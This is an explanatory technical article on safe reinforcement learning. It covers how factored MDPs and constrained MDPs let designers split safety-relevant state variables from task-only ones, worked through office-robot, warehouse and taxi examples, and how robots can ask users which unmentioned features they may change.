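# Splitting a decision problem into reward-relevant and safety-relevant parts: factored states and the assumptions behind the split

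## Decision problems, state variables and safety costs

Splitting a decision problem into reward-relevant and safety-relevant parts is a technique from planning and from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error. A designer describes the world with separate variables, identifies which ones bear on harm, and keeps those apart from the variables that matter only for the task. If the separation holds, which depends on the problem, the designer can check safety on a small model and let the agent learn the rest by trying things.

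### Markov decision processes

The standard model of a decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, explain it with an office robot that fetches coffee, collects its user's mail and tidies the lab. At each step the robot is in some state, a full description of the situation, including where the robot is and whether mail is waiting. The robot then takes an action, such as moving to the next room or picking up the mail. The state and action determine how likely each possible next state is. These likelihoods are called transition probabilities. For example, when the robot tries to move from the office to the mailroom, it gets there with probability 0.9 and stays where it is with probability 0.1.

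The last component is the reward, the number the agent earns at each step for doing its task. In one version of the example, the robot earns 10 whenever no mail is waiting and it is carrying none. Suppose the mailbox starts empty, mail arrives, and the robot picks it up, carries it through two rooms and hands it over. Over these six states, the robot earns 10 in the first, 10 in the last and nothing in between, for a total of 20.

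The Markov assumption is that the present state contains everything from the past that helps predict the next state. Whether it holds depends more on how the state is described than on the world, so a designer can often fix a description that fails it. For example, a rule against leaving mail in the box for more than ten minutes can't be applied to states that don't record how long the mail has been there. Adding a timer to the state makes the rule work, but it also creates many more states.

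A policy specifies which action the agent takes, or the probability of each action, in every state at every step. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward over the horizon, which is the number of steps the problem lasts. An agent that can see the whole state and only has to maximize reward never needs to randomize.

### State variables

Boutilier, Dean and Hanks describe an office robot's world by six features. The robot's location and the tidiness of the lab each have five possible values. The other four features are yes-or-no: whether mail is waiting, whether the robot has mail, whether there is an unmet request for coffee, and whether the robot has coffee. That makes 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 400 states. A full table of transition probabilities for a single action has 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries, and one more yes-or-no feature would quadruple that number.

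We don't have to fill in that table. Each feature is a state variable, a state is a list of their values, and in most problems each variable depends on only a few variables from the previous step, called its parents. When the robot moves counterclockwise, its next location depends only on its present location, and the lab's tidiness depends only on its previous tidiness. If each variable's only parent is itself, two five-valued variables need 25 numbers each and four yes-or-no variables need 4 each, for a total of 66.

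An MDP in this form is a factored MDP. Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt (1995), in *Exploiting Structure in Policy Construction*, use this form in an algorithm that finds optimal policies without listing the states one by one. Their later paper, *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations* (2000), reports large savings on some types of problem and poor performance on others.

The transition probability of a factored MDP is a product with one factor per variable:

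P(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ P(s′[Xᵢ] | s[Pa(Xᵢ)], a)

Here s is the present state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The value of variable Xᵢ in the next state is s′[Xᵢ], and s[Pa(Xᵢ)] gives the present values of its parents under action a. If the robot tries to move from the office to the mailroom and succeeds with probability 0.9, and a new coffee request arrives with probability 0.2 at any step, then the probability that the robot reaches the mailroom and a new request is outstanding is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

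Multiplying the probabilities of each variable's next value is valid only if those values are independent given the current state and action. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks give a counterexample. A robot carrying coffee and mail spills the coffee with probability 0.3 when it leaves the hallway, and if it spills the coffee, it also loses the mail with probability 0.5. The probability of losing both is therefore 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Considered separately, the probability of losing the coffee is 0.3 and the probability of losing the mail is 0.15, which multiply to 0.045. A designer who used this product would underestimate the risk of losing both by a factor of more than three. To avoid this error, the designer can let one variable's next value depend on the other's or combine the two variables into one.

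### Costs, budgets and the constrained MDP

The model so far does not represent harm. One way to include it is to subtract it from the reward. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks do this with the effort of acting: if each action except staying put subtracts 1, the mail delivery above takes four such actions and the total drops from 20 to 16. This works for effort, but with harm, a large enough reward can outweigh any amount of it, and the designer has to set the relative weight of harm and reward correctly in advance. Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, considers it far from trivial to engineer one reward signal that produces both performance and safety, and recommends a separate signal for safety.

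A constrained MDP does that. It has everything an MDP has, plus a cost, which is a separate number that records harm or risk at each step, and a budget, which is the largest expected total cost the designer will allow. (From here on "cost" always has this meaning, and never the price that the office robot pays for moving.) With H steps, the problem is to choose the policy π that achieves

maximum of E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_H], subject to E[C₁ + C₂ + … + C_H] ≤ budget

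where Rₜ and Cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, and E is the average over everything that chance might do when the agent follows π. A policy whose expected cost is above the budget is unsafe by definition, however much reward it brings in.

The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which its publisher, Routledge, presents as a unified approach to problems where one controller optimizes one objective under limits on others. The idea is older. Kallenberg's *Derman's book as inspiration* (2012) lists additional constraints among the main elements of Derman's 1970 book on Markovian decision processes.

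The budget limits the average cost across runs, so it doesn't rule out harm in any particular run. If a harmful event has a cost of 1 and can happen at most once per run, a budget of 0.1 allows it in one run out of ten. If the event can happen many times per run, the same budget also allows ten harmful events in one run out of a hundred. A budget can also mean that the best policy has to randomize. For example, if a useful action has a cost of 1 each time and the budget is 0.1, the agent can't always take the action, but never taking it may sacrifice reward unnecessarily.

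### What a split offers

Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021), in *AlwaysSafe*, start from the observation that most of a state description often matters only for the reward. A robot arm that overheats after too many movements in a row needs the same limit on movements wherever its target is. Stairs are dangerous to a mobile robot regardless of its destination. A poster by the same researchers about this work gives the example of a taxi, which can be kept from running out of fuel without knowing where the passenger is.

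The safety variables are the variables that the cost depends on and every variable that can influence those over time. For the taxi, they might be the fuel level and the taxi's position, since it can refuel only in certain places. The passenger's position is a task-only variable because it affects the reward but is not a safety variable. A safety abstraction maps a state to its safety variables alone. The safety model consists of the transition probabilities and costs of the safety variables, while the full model covers the transitions, rewards and costs of all the variables.

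The first benefit of the split is that the safety model is easier to check. Suppose the only harm that matters in the office is coffee spilled on the way out of the hallway, and the chance of a spill depends only on where the robot is and whether it has coffee. Then the safety variables are location and coffee, and the safety model has 10 states instead of the full model's 400, few enough for a person to check by hand. If an engineer later adds a binary variable for the color of the user's mug, the number of states in the full model doubles, but the safety model stays the same.

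The split also helps with learning. An agent that trains in the real world has to stay within the budget while it still knows very little, whereas in a simulator it can break things freely and only the final policy matters. Ordinary exploration is poorly suited to real-world training because the agent learns what an action does by taking it. But if the safety model is supplied in advance, the agent can predict how its actions will affect the safety variables even if it knows nothing about passengers, mugs and targets.

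All of this assumes that someone has the safety model. Simão and colleagues call the assumption reasonable because nobody should deploy a learning agent in a safety-critical setting without thoroughly understanding what makes it safe. That seems right as a rule for engineers, but it gives less reason to believe that their model will be correct, since they can write down a safety model that omits a relevant variable as easily as one that includes it.

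### Functions, dynamics and observations

"Separable" can describe a problem's reward and cost functions, its dynamics (which variables influence which), or what the agent observes. A problem can be separable in one of these respects but not in another.

In a factored problem, the total reward and the total cost at each step are usually sums of small pieces, each depending on a few variables. The reward and cost functions are separate when no variable appears in both. A taxi company, for example, might reward delivered passengers and assign a cost to an empty tank. One can check this separation by reading the two definitions, which is perhaps why it is tempting to check nothing else.

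Even if the safety cost depends only on fuel, a safety model may need other variables to predict how the fuel changes. Suppose a taxi has 10 units of fuel, is 10 steps from the filling station, and burns 1 unit per step when empty but 1.2 with a passenger aboard. A safety model that leaves out the passenger predicts that the taxi will just reach the station, but with a passenger it runs out of fuel during the ninth step. Whether a passenger is aboard is therefore a safety variable, even though it doesn't appear in the cost function. The safety model can ignore influence in the other direction, because an empty tank delays the passenger but that delay doesn't change the fuel level.

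Koller and Parr (2000) point out in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* that the value function (the expected total reward from each state onward) usually doesn't break into small pieces, even when the transitions and rewards both do. Over time it comes to depend on every variable that influences a reward, directly or indirectly. Expected total cost is also a sum over future steps, so it likewise comes to depend on every variable that influences a cost.

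Conversely, two variables can have separate dynamics while the safety cost depends on both. Suppose a floor is wet with probability 0.1 and, independently, a person is walking on it with probability 0.1. If the harm is a person walking on a wet floor, its probability is 0.01, and calculating it requires the models of both variables.

The discussion so far assumes that the agent sees the true state, but real agents rely on imperfect sensors. When the office robot checks the mailbox, its sensor reports mail with probability 0.92 if there is some and with probability 0.05 if there is none. Outside the mailroom, it always reports none. The robot therefore has to act on a belief, which is its probabilities over the variables it can't observe directly. If it initially gives waiting mail a probability of 0.2 and the sensor in the mailroom reports none, that probability drops to about 0.02. Sensor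 errors also matter for safety, since a taxi with a bad fuel gauge can still run out of fuel, even if fuel has nothing to do with passengers in either the functions or the dynamics. Simão lists partial observability among the challenges that still need attention.

### The six-state example

Simão and colleagues illustrate their method on a problem small enough to work out by hand. Its state variables are x, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and y, which can be 0 or 1, so there are six states. The problem has two actions, a and b, and two steps. The agent can see both variables.

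The agent starts at x = 0. Either action takes it to x = 1 with no reward or cost. In the same step, y becomes 0 with probability 0.9 or 1 with probability 0.1. At x = 1 the agent chooses again, and this choice affects the outcome.

| State at the second step | Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 0 | a | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1, y = 0 | b | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1, y = 1 | a | 0 | 1 |
| x = 1, y = 1 | b | 1 | 0 |

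After that x becomes 2 and the run is over. The budget is 0.1.

In the cost column, action a costs 1 at x = 1 and action b costs 0, whatever the value of y. The variable x goes from 0 to 1 to 2 regardless of y or the action taken. So x is the only safety variable, and y is a task-only variable. The safety abstraction drops y, leaving a safety model with three states in a fixed order and a cost of 1 for taking a in the middle one. The probability 0.9 doesn't appear in this model. The reward depends on both x and y, which is normal, since a split rarely divides the variables into one set for reward and another for safety. It only requires that the safety costs and the changes in the safety variables don't depend on the other variables.

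Splitting the state into separate variables doesn't split the decision, because the agent takes one action per step and that action determines both the reward and the cost. Each run passes through x = 1 exactly once, so the expected cost is the probability of taking action a there, which the budget limits to 0.1. But y = 0 in nine runs out of ten, and in those runs a is the only action that earns any reward. An agent that always took the rewarded action would have an expected cost of 0.9, nine times the budget.

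## Finding the variables that safety depends on

In the six-state example, it is easy to see that x is the only safety variable. Most problems have more variables, and some of them affect the cost only through others, so a designer needs a procedure for finding them. The standard one works backwards from the cost function:

1. List every variable that appears in the cost function.
2. Add the parents, under every action, of each variable on the list.
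3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The result is the ancestor closure of the cost function. It is closed in the sense that it contains all the parents of all its members. Simão and colleagues write it as

Anc(Δ) = Δ if Pa(Δ) ⊆ Δ, and otherwise Anc(Δ ∪ Pa(Δ))

where Δ is a set of variables and Pa(Δ) is the set of their parents under any action. Every round except the last adds at least one variable, so the procedure can't take more rounds than there are variables. It uses only the list of parents and never has to go through the states.

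The idea is older than its use for safety. Boutilier and colleagues describe the same procedure starting from the reward, whereas a designer concerned with safety starts from the cost. They trace this kind of simplification to ABSTRIPS, Sacerdoti's 1974 planner, which ranked the facts in a problem by how critical they were to the solution and deleted the least critical. Dearden and Boutilier, in *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, automate the choice of variables by deriving it from the descriptions of the actions.

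### The procedure applied to a warehouse robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels to shelves in a warehouse where a second robot is working. The state has fifteen variables: the robot's own position (100 cells), the other robot's position (100 cells), the robot's speed (stopped, slow or fast), whether the floor is wet, whether each of ten parcels is aboard, and the target shelf (20 shelves). The cost is 1 whenever both robots are in the same cell.

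The robot's next position depends on its present position and speed. Its next speed depends on its present speed and, if it is braking, on whether the floor is wet. The other robot drives a fixed route, and the floor dries at a rate that the other variables don't affect, so the other robot's position and the floor's wetness each have only themselves as a parent.

| Step | Variables added | States so far |
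|---|---|---|
| Cost function | Both positions | 10,000 |
| First round of parents | Speed | 30,000 |
| Second round | Wet floor | 60,000 |
| Third round | None | 60,000 |

The safety model has 100 × 100 × 3 × 2 = 60,000 states. The full model also includes 20 target shelves and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of parcels, so it has 20,480 times as many states, or 1,228,800,000.

Step 2 needs to cover every action. The wet floor affects the robot's speed only when the robot brakes, so a designer who worked out the parents of speed from the other actions alone would miss the floor.

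The target shelf isn't a safety variable, even though it largely determines where the robot goes. It affects the robot's position only through the agent's choice of actions, and a variable's parents are the things that still affect it once the action is given. If the other robot received our robot's target by radio and changed its route to keep clear, the target would be a parent of the other robot's position, and the safety model would need to include it.

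### Why the closed set is enough

Dropping variables merges all the states that differ only in those variables. Simão and colleagues call an abstraction φ cost-model-irrelevant if any two states s₁ and s₂ that it merges satisfy two conditions, for every action a and every merged state m:

C(s₁, a) = C(s₂, a)

Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ P(s′ | s₂, a), where both sums run over the states s′ that φ maps to m

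Two states are merged only if each action has the same cost in both and leads to each merged state with the same probability. An agent that knows only the merged state can therefore predict future costs as well as one that knows the full state.

The ancestor closure satisfies both conditions, and the proof is short. Let K be the closed set and D the variables that the abstraction drops, and take two states that agree on K. The cost function uses only variables in K, so the costs are equal. For the second condition, recall that the probability of a next state is a product with one factor per variable. Fix the next values of the variables in K and sum over all the next values of those in D. The factors for D sum to 1, which leaves

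∏ P(s′[Xᵢ] | s[Pa(Xᵢ)], a), with one factor for each Xᵢ in K

Each of these factors depends only on the parents of Xᵢ. Since K is closed, those parents are in K, where the two states agree. The product is therefore the same for both states. Simão and colleagues give the same argument in eight steps in their supplement.

The definition doesn't mention reward, which is why the abstraction in the six-state example can drop y.

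If merged states don't have equal costs, the merged model has to use a weighted average, which can badly misstate the true cost. Suppose we change the six-state example so that action a costs 1 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1. A designer who still drops y and weights the two states equally gets a cost of 0.5 for a at x = 1. An agent that chooses a with probability 2/9 when y = 0 and never when y = 1 takes the action in 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.2 of its runs. Its expected cost in the merged model is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, exactly the budget, but its true expected cost is 0.2. When the abstraction is cost-model-irrelevant, the choice of weights makes no difference because the merged states have equal costs.

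The proof also assumes that the variables' next values are independent given the present state and action. Koller and Parr guarantee this by letting influences run only from one time step to the next. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 2013) also allows one variable to influence another within the same time step, so step 2 must then include same-step parents. For example, if the office robot's cost is for lost mail, the designer might represent a coffee spill as a variable that affects the mail in the same time step. When the robot leaves the hallway with both mail and coffee, it loses the mail with probability 0.15, but without coffee that probability is 0. A designer who follows only the influences from the previous time step will miss the spill, and will therefore also miss the coffee variable.

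Current work on shields, which block actions judged too risky, merges states in the same way. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) builds a shield on a safety abstraction and proves that every policy the shield allows is safe in the full problem. The proof that the shield also allows a nearly optimal safe policy requires that the history of merged states and actions determine the history of full states. The six-state example doesn't meet this condition, since the agent's arrival at x = 1 reveals nothing about y. So a correct safety abstraction is enough for safety, but it may reduce the reward the agent can achieve.

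### Stopping at the direct parents

Unlike parents, more distant ancestors take several steps to influence a variable. Suppose the warehouse designer stops after the first round, with only both positions and the speed in the model. This 30,000-state model predicts the next positions perfectly because it contains all of their parents, so checking its collision predictions one step ahead would reveal no problem. But the model mispredicts the next speed, and that error affects the position only one step later.

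For example, suppose an attempt to brake fails with probability 0.01 on a dry floor and 0.3 on a wet one. The floor is wet in one run out of ten, and it stays wet or dry for the whole run. The robot is driving toward the other robot and has time for two attempts, so it crashes only if both fail. A model that leaves out whether the floor is wet uses the average failure rate, 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.039, and predicts a crash with probability 0.039² ≈ 0.0015. The true probability is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.3² ≈ 0.0091, about six times as high. If the budget for crash probability is 0.005, a planner using this model would accept a plan that exceeds it.

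The average failure rate is correct for a single attempt, but the model wrongly treats the second attempt as independent of the first. A first failure is strong evidence that the floor is wet, so the second attempt will probably go badly too. *Proximity-Based Non-uniform Abstractions for Approximate Planning* (Baum, Nicholson and Dix, 2014) illustrates this error with a closed door. It makes sense to keep trying the door if opening it succeeds at random, but if the planner has merely ignored whether the door is open, the robot will find it closed every time it comes back. Omitting a variable that matters therefore breaks the Markov assumption, because the past now helps to predict the future.

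### One more dependency

Now suppose the parcels lengthen the robot's braking distance. At the fast speed, an empty robot needs two cells to stop and a fully loaded one needs four. If the robot brakes three cells from the other robot, it stops in time when empty and crashes when full. At the slow speed, it can always stop in one cell.

The cost function hasn't changed, but the ten parcel variables are now parents of speed and enter the closure in the second round. Whether a parcel is aboard depends on whether it was aboard before and on the robot's position, which is already on the list. The safety model therefore has 60,000 × 1,024 = 61,440,000 states, which is only a twentieth of the full model but too many to check by hand.

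A further dependency would remove the split. If the robot can unload parcels only at the target shelf, the target is a parent of the parcel variables. The closure then contains all fifteen variables, so the safety model has as many states as the full model.

Simão and colleagues include test problems at both extremes. In one, moving has a cost of 1 and staying put has a cost of 0 in every state, so the abstraction merges all three states into one. In another, an agent walks across a 4 by 6 grid with a cliff along one edge. The cost depends on both coordinates, so the abstraction can't drop any variables.

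### When almost every variable matters

There is some reason to expect large closures. As with Koller and Parr's value functions, any chain of influence is enough to include a variable, however weakly or rarely it affects the cost.

Baum and colleagues give another reason, which is that designers normally leave out irrelevant variables from the start, so most of those that remain can be expected to matter. In one of their problems, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid with three doors and damages itself if it hits a wall or a closed door. The six variables are the robot's two coordinates, the state of each door, and whether the robot is damaged. If the cost is damage, the closure contains all six, even though the best route uses only one door.

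This objection is weaker when the description of the world wasn't written for one task. A general description of a warehouse might include shelf labels and delivery addresses for other jobs, and the closure would then remove much of it. Baum and colleagues also expect abstraction to help when the problem description comes from a more general source.

Boutilier and colleagues point out that because the procedure selects the variables before anyone knows the policy, it includes influences that the agent could easily avoid. For example, a robot that never goes near the second door doesn't need to know whether that door is open.

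### Restricting behavior so that fewer variables matter

*CAMPs* (Chitnis, Silver and colleagues, 2020) first defines a variable as relevant if it can influence the reward at any later step. In all four of the paper's test domains, every variable is relevant by this definition. The paper then restricts the agent to a context, which is a set of permitted values for some of the variables, and counts a variable as relevant only if it can influence the reward within that context. In the paper's example, the weather outside is irrelevant to a household robot as long as the robot stays indoors.

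The resulting smaller problem is called a CAMP, or context-specific abstract Markov decision process. It drops the variables that are irrelevant in the context. To discourage plans that leave the context, it adds an absorbing state with a reward of minus infinity, which the agent enters if it leaves. To choose contexts, Chitnis and colleagues find the best one for each training task and train a neural network to predict the best context for a new task.

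In one domain, a simulated robot has to reach an object in a building with about 20 movable obstacles. If the robot stays out of certain rooms, it can ignore the obstacles in them. In another, the robot has to move two objects from a crowded table into bins. If it grasps them only from above, it can ignore the 15 other objects on the table. Chitnis and colleagues trained on 50 tasks in each of these domains and tested on 10 new ones, averaging over ten runs. The score was the reward minus a penalty for computing time.

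| Method | Movable obstacles | Table and bins |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with all variables | 242 | 335 |
| Restricting behavior but keeping all variables | 707 | 453 |
| CAMP (restricting behavior and dropping variables) | 896 | 744 |

The restriction alone helps by reducing the number of plans to consider, and dropping variables helps further. CAMPs saved time and sometimes also earned more reward, because planning with all the variables could hit the 60-second limit before finding a good plan. They also beat a planner designed specifically for movable obstacles, which scored 826. They did less well in a cooking domain where the tasks were very similar. A neural network that picked actions directly scored −145 there, compared with −286 for CAMPs and −414 for full planning.

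These experiments measure planning efficiency, not safety, but the same method can shrink a safety model. The warehouse robot's load affects its braking only at the fast speed. If the designer forbids that speed, the closure no longer includes the parcels and the speed has only two values, leaving 100 × 100 × 2 × 2 = 40,000 states instead of 61,440,000.

The drawback is that the robot never drives fast. If the fast speed is two cells per step and the slow speed is one, a trip of 20 cells takes about 20 steps instead of 10. Chitnis and colleagues say that a CAMP usually doesn't preserve the best policy and can even rule out every solution, for instance when the robot is limited to grasping from above and the object is too wide for that.

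Safety also requires enforcing the context outside the planning model. An infinite penalty in the model keeps the planner from choosing to leave the context, but a loaded robot can still gather speed on a ramp, and the 40,000-state model no longer describes it once it is going fast. The designer needs something like a speed limiter, and should count any remaining chance of leaving the context as a chance of harm.

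The restriction also has to actually remove the dependency. Chitnis and colleagues estimate dependencies with an algorithm that treats every pair of variables as independent unless a sample shows an influence. In the two robot domains, it samples 25 combinations of state and action for each context. If a dependency shows up in only 1% of combinations, 25 independent samples will all miss it with probability 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78. Chitnis and colleagues found the method good enough for planning, where a mistake usually leads to a worse plan. In a safety model, a missed dependency leaves out a safety variable, so I would want the independence to follow from the robot's design and not only from samples.

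### Merging states instead of dropping variables

The closure either keeps or drops a variable entirely, which can be wasteful. If all the parcels weigh the same, only the number aboard affects the braking distance. There are 1,024 combinations of parcels but only 11 possible totals. A safety model that records only the total has 60,000 × 11 = 660,000 states, about a hundredth as many as one that records each parcel.

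Simão and colleagues note that their closure isn't necessarily the most compact abstraction, and refer to work by Givan, Dean and Greig on finding smaller ones, an approach called model minimization. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that groups states into blocks. For a safety model, it would start by grouping states that have the same costs. It then splits any block in which two states have different probabilities of moving to some other block. When no more splits are needed, the blocks satisfy the definition of cost-model irrelevance, and no smaller set of blocks that respects the costs does so.

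Whether the algorithm can merge the parcel combinations depends on the robot's actions. If the actions are "load one more parcel" and "unload one parcel", the next total depends only on the present total, so 11 groups are enough. But the actions might instead load or unload particular parcels. If only one of two four-parcel loads includes parcel 3, the action "load parcel 3" leaves that load at four parcels and raises the other to five, so the algorithm has to separate them. The same argument applies to any two different loads of equal size, so the algorithm ends up with all 1,024 combinations.

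Model minimization also takes much more computation than finding the closure. Dean and colleagues explain that the splitting operations are NP-hard when states are described by variables, so no known method is fast in every case. Even the smallest exact model can be exponentially larger than the original factored description.

They therefore propose merging states whose rewards and transition probabilities differ by at most some ε. The merged model gives each probability as a range, and these ranges yield valid upper and lower bounds on a policy's value. For costs, a designer could use the upper bound. In the braking example, merging wet and dry floors gives a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.3. The upper bound on a crash after two attempts is 0.3² = 0.09, which is safe to rely on but about ten times the true figure of 0.0091. With a budget of 0.05, the robot would have to reject a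 plan whose true risk is within the budget. Finding the smallest approximate model is also hard. Even-Dar and Mansour prove in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that this is NP-hard even when the states are listed in a table.

Dearden and Boutilier consider a simpler approximation that ignores weak influences when building the list of relevant variables. They bound the resulting error but acknowledge that tight bounds are difficult to get. Small probabilities also add up over a run. If an ignored effect causes harm with probability 0.001 at each step, the probability of harm within 100 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, nearly all of a budget of 0.1.

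### Sorting the variables

Running the procedure again from the reward function gives the variables that matter for the task. Comparing the two closures sorts every variable into one of four groups. Suppose the warehouse robot is rewarded for delivering parcels to the target shelf, and a collision adds cost but doesn't slow the robot down. In the version where the load doesn't affect braking, the groups are as follows.

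| Group | In the cost closure? | In the reward closure? | Warehouse variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | Yes | Own position, speed, wet floor |
| Safety only | Yes | No | Other robot's position |
| Task-only | No | Yes | Ten parcels, target shelf |
| Irrelevant | No | No | None |

The safety model needs both the shared variables and the safety-only ones. Adding shelves doesn't change the safety model as long as they add no new influence on a safety variable. But if the load affects braking, the parcels become shared variables instead of task-only ones, and adding an eleventh parcel doubles the size of the safety model.

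The last group is empty because every variable in the warehouse description affects at least one of the two functions. The mug's color would belong there if the description included it. But "irrelevant" here means only that a variable doesn't influence the reward and cost functions as the designer wrote them. If neither function includes a vase in the corridor, and the vase doesn't get in the robot's way, the procedure classifies it as irrelevant even if its owner would be very upset to find it broken.

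## Deciding which unmentioned features an agent may change

If nobody has written a cost function, the closure procedure starts with an empty list, finds no parents to add and returns no safety variables, so every plan has an expected cost of zero. This is common because people usually tell a robot what job to do without mentioning things like a vase in the corridor. A designer could instead assign a cost to every change in the world, but then the robot couldn't move, because its own position is a state variable. So somebody has to decide which unmentioned features the agent may change.

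### Side effects that the planning model leaves out

The vase appears in the state description, but a designer who describes only what the task needs may leave other features out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. The robot's model includes everything that affects the time, but not the fact that the box dirties the rug. Suppose the route over the rug takes 10 steps and the route around it takes 12. If no variable records whether the rug is clean, both routes end in the same state of the model, so the route over the rug is better according to the model, and a better planner would only find it more reliably.

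More careful design can prevent some side effects, but not all. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) points out that side effects are hard to foresee, that systems are often used in places unlike those where their designers tested them, and that people differ in what they mind. In one of its examples, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The problem was discovered only after the product reached Asia.

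A model can also contain every variable and still omit a harmful outcome. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) studies models that speed up planning by keeping only some of each action's possible outcomes. In its example, a robot on a sidewalk slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. A model that keeps only the most likely outcome sets the probability of sliding to 0 at both speeds, so the planner has no reason to choose the lower one. If the robot does slide, it has no plan for its new position and has to work one out in the street.

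Their remedy is to use the full model for actions that could well lead to a risky state and the most likely outcome for all other actions. They tested this on electric car charging, with 25 problems under each of four reward functions. Planning with the most likely outcome alone led to an average of 12 to 20 unplanned arrivals in risky states, depending on the reward function. The mixed model led to none and still cut planning time by 21% to 46%. But a person had to specify which features make a state risky, so the method helps only with dangers that someone has already thought of.

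### Free, locked and unknown features

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, let the agent ask the user which features, their term for state variables, it may change. They sort features into three groups. The agent knows that it may change the free features and must never change the locked ones. It doesn't know the user's view of the rest, the unknown features, so it treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

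The best policy that follows this rule is the safely-optimal policy, and a linear program finds it. For each state s and action a, let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes a in s, with later steps counting less by a discount factor γ. The program chooses x to achieve

maximum of Σ x(s, a) R(s, a), subject to

Σ x(s′, a′) = γ Σ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) + [1 if s′ is the initial state, otherwise 0], for every state s′, where the first sum runs over the actions a′

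x(s, a) = 0 for every action a and every state s in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value

The first constraint makes the visits consistent with the transition probabilities, and the second keeps the agent out of every state where it has changed something without permission.

This amounts to a constrained MDP with a cost of 1 in each forbidden state and a budget of 0, so the closure procedure can again start from the locked and unknown features. Permissions also shrink the safety model. When the user declares a yes-or-no feature free, that feature leaves the cost function, and the safety model halves in size unless the feature influences another safety variable.

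### Finding the features worth asking about

In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet. The other routes go through door 1, which is open, and then door 2, which is closed, with boxes 1 and 2 in the way. There is also a box 3 and a door 3. The robot knows it may change its own location and the switch. It doesn't know whether it may dirty the carpet, move the boxes (which might contain something fragile) or open the closed doors.

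Asking the user about every unknown feature would be tedious, and some answers would make no difference. Zhang and colleagues call an unknown feature relevant if the best safe policy would change it under some set of answers. To find the relevant features, the robot plans as if nothing were locked and notes which unknown features the plan changes. It then locks combinations of the features already noted, plans again each time, and adds any other unknown features the new plan changes.

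| Features assumed locked | Best remaining route | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Across the carpet | Carpet |
| Carpet | Move box 1, open door 2 | Box 1, door 2 |
| Carpet, box 1 | Move box 2, open door 2 | Box 2, door 2 |
| Carpet, box 1, box 2 | Walk around the boxes, open door 2 | Door 2 |
| Carpet, door 2 | None | None |

None of the robot's plans change box 3 or door 3, so it has no reason to ask about them. The four relevant features can be locked in 16 combinations, but the robot can skip planning for 11 of them. For example, locking only box 1 doesn't require a new plan, because the route across the carpet doesn't affect box 1. If no route exists with the carpet and door 2 locked, locking a box as well can't create one.

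The search finds every relevant feature, but in the worst case it has to make a plan for every combination of these features. With 20 features, that is about a million plans.

### Choosing a question by its worst case

Suppose the user has already allowed the robot to open door 2. The robot then has a safe route around the boxes, but that route is the slowest of the four. If the robot may ask the user only one more question, about at most k features, it should choose the question carefully.

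Zhang and colleagues choose by minimax regret. Let F be the set of features that the user would in fact allow the robot to change, and let u(q, F) be the value of the best safe policy after the user answers question q. The maximum regret of q is

MR(q) = maximum over q′ and F of [u(q′, F) − u(q, F)]

where q′ is any other question of the same size. This is the most that the robot could lose by asking q when another question would have been better. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

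In their slides, Zhang and colleagues compare two questions with maximum regrets of 10 and 1. These numbers follow from the total rewards of four routes: crossing carpets 1 and 2 gives 0, crossing only carpet 1 gives −1, crossing only carpet 3 gives −10, and avoiding all three gives −20. The robot may ask about two carpets. A greedy method asks about carpets 1 and 2 because they are on the best route. But if the user would allow only carpet 3, the robot gets −20 instead of −10, a regret of 10. If it asks about carpets 1 and 3, the worst case is that the user allows carpet 1 and would also have allowed carpet 2. The robot then gets −1 instead of 0, a regret of 1.

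The experiments used a 6-by-6 grid with 10 carpets in random places and the switch in the far corner. Crossing a carpet did not affect the reward, while every other cell had a random reward between −1 and 0, so the robot usually did better on the carpets. The left column and the top row never had carpets, which guaranteed a safe route. Over 1,500 trials, the minimax method always matched an exhaustive search and took much less time. The greedy method did well with small questions but did worse by comparison as k grew. The advantage of the minimax method was largest with k = 4 and all 10 carpets relevant, which gives 210 possible questions. When k was close to 10, every method did well because there were few possible questions to choose from.

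Minimax regret ignores how likely each answer is. When Zhang and colleagues gave every feature the same probability p of being free and measured expected regret, the minimax method still beat the greedy one, except when p was close to 0 or 1.

The linear program alone determines what the robot may do, so a rushed or approximate search for questions can waste the user's time but can't make the robot less safe.

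### When the robot starts without a safe plan

In the original carpet example, the robot has no safe route until it gets permission to change some feature. Standing still changes nothing, but it leaves the switch on. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, therefore count a policy as safe only if it also reaches the goal. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either has a safe policy or can prove that none exists. It starts with a probability that each feature is free to change, and tries to minimize the expected number of questions.

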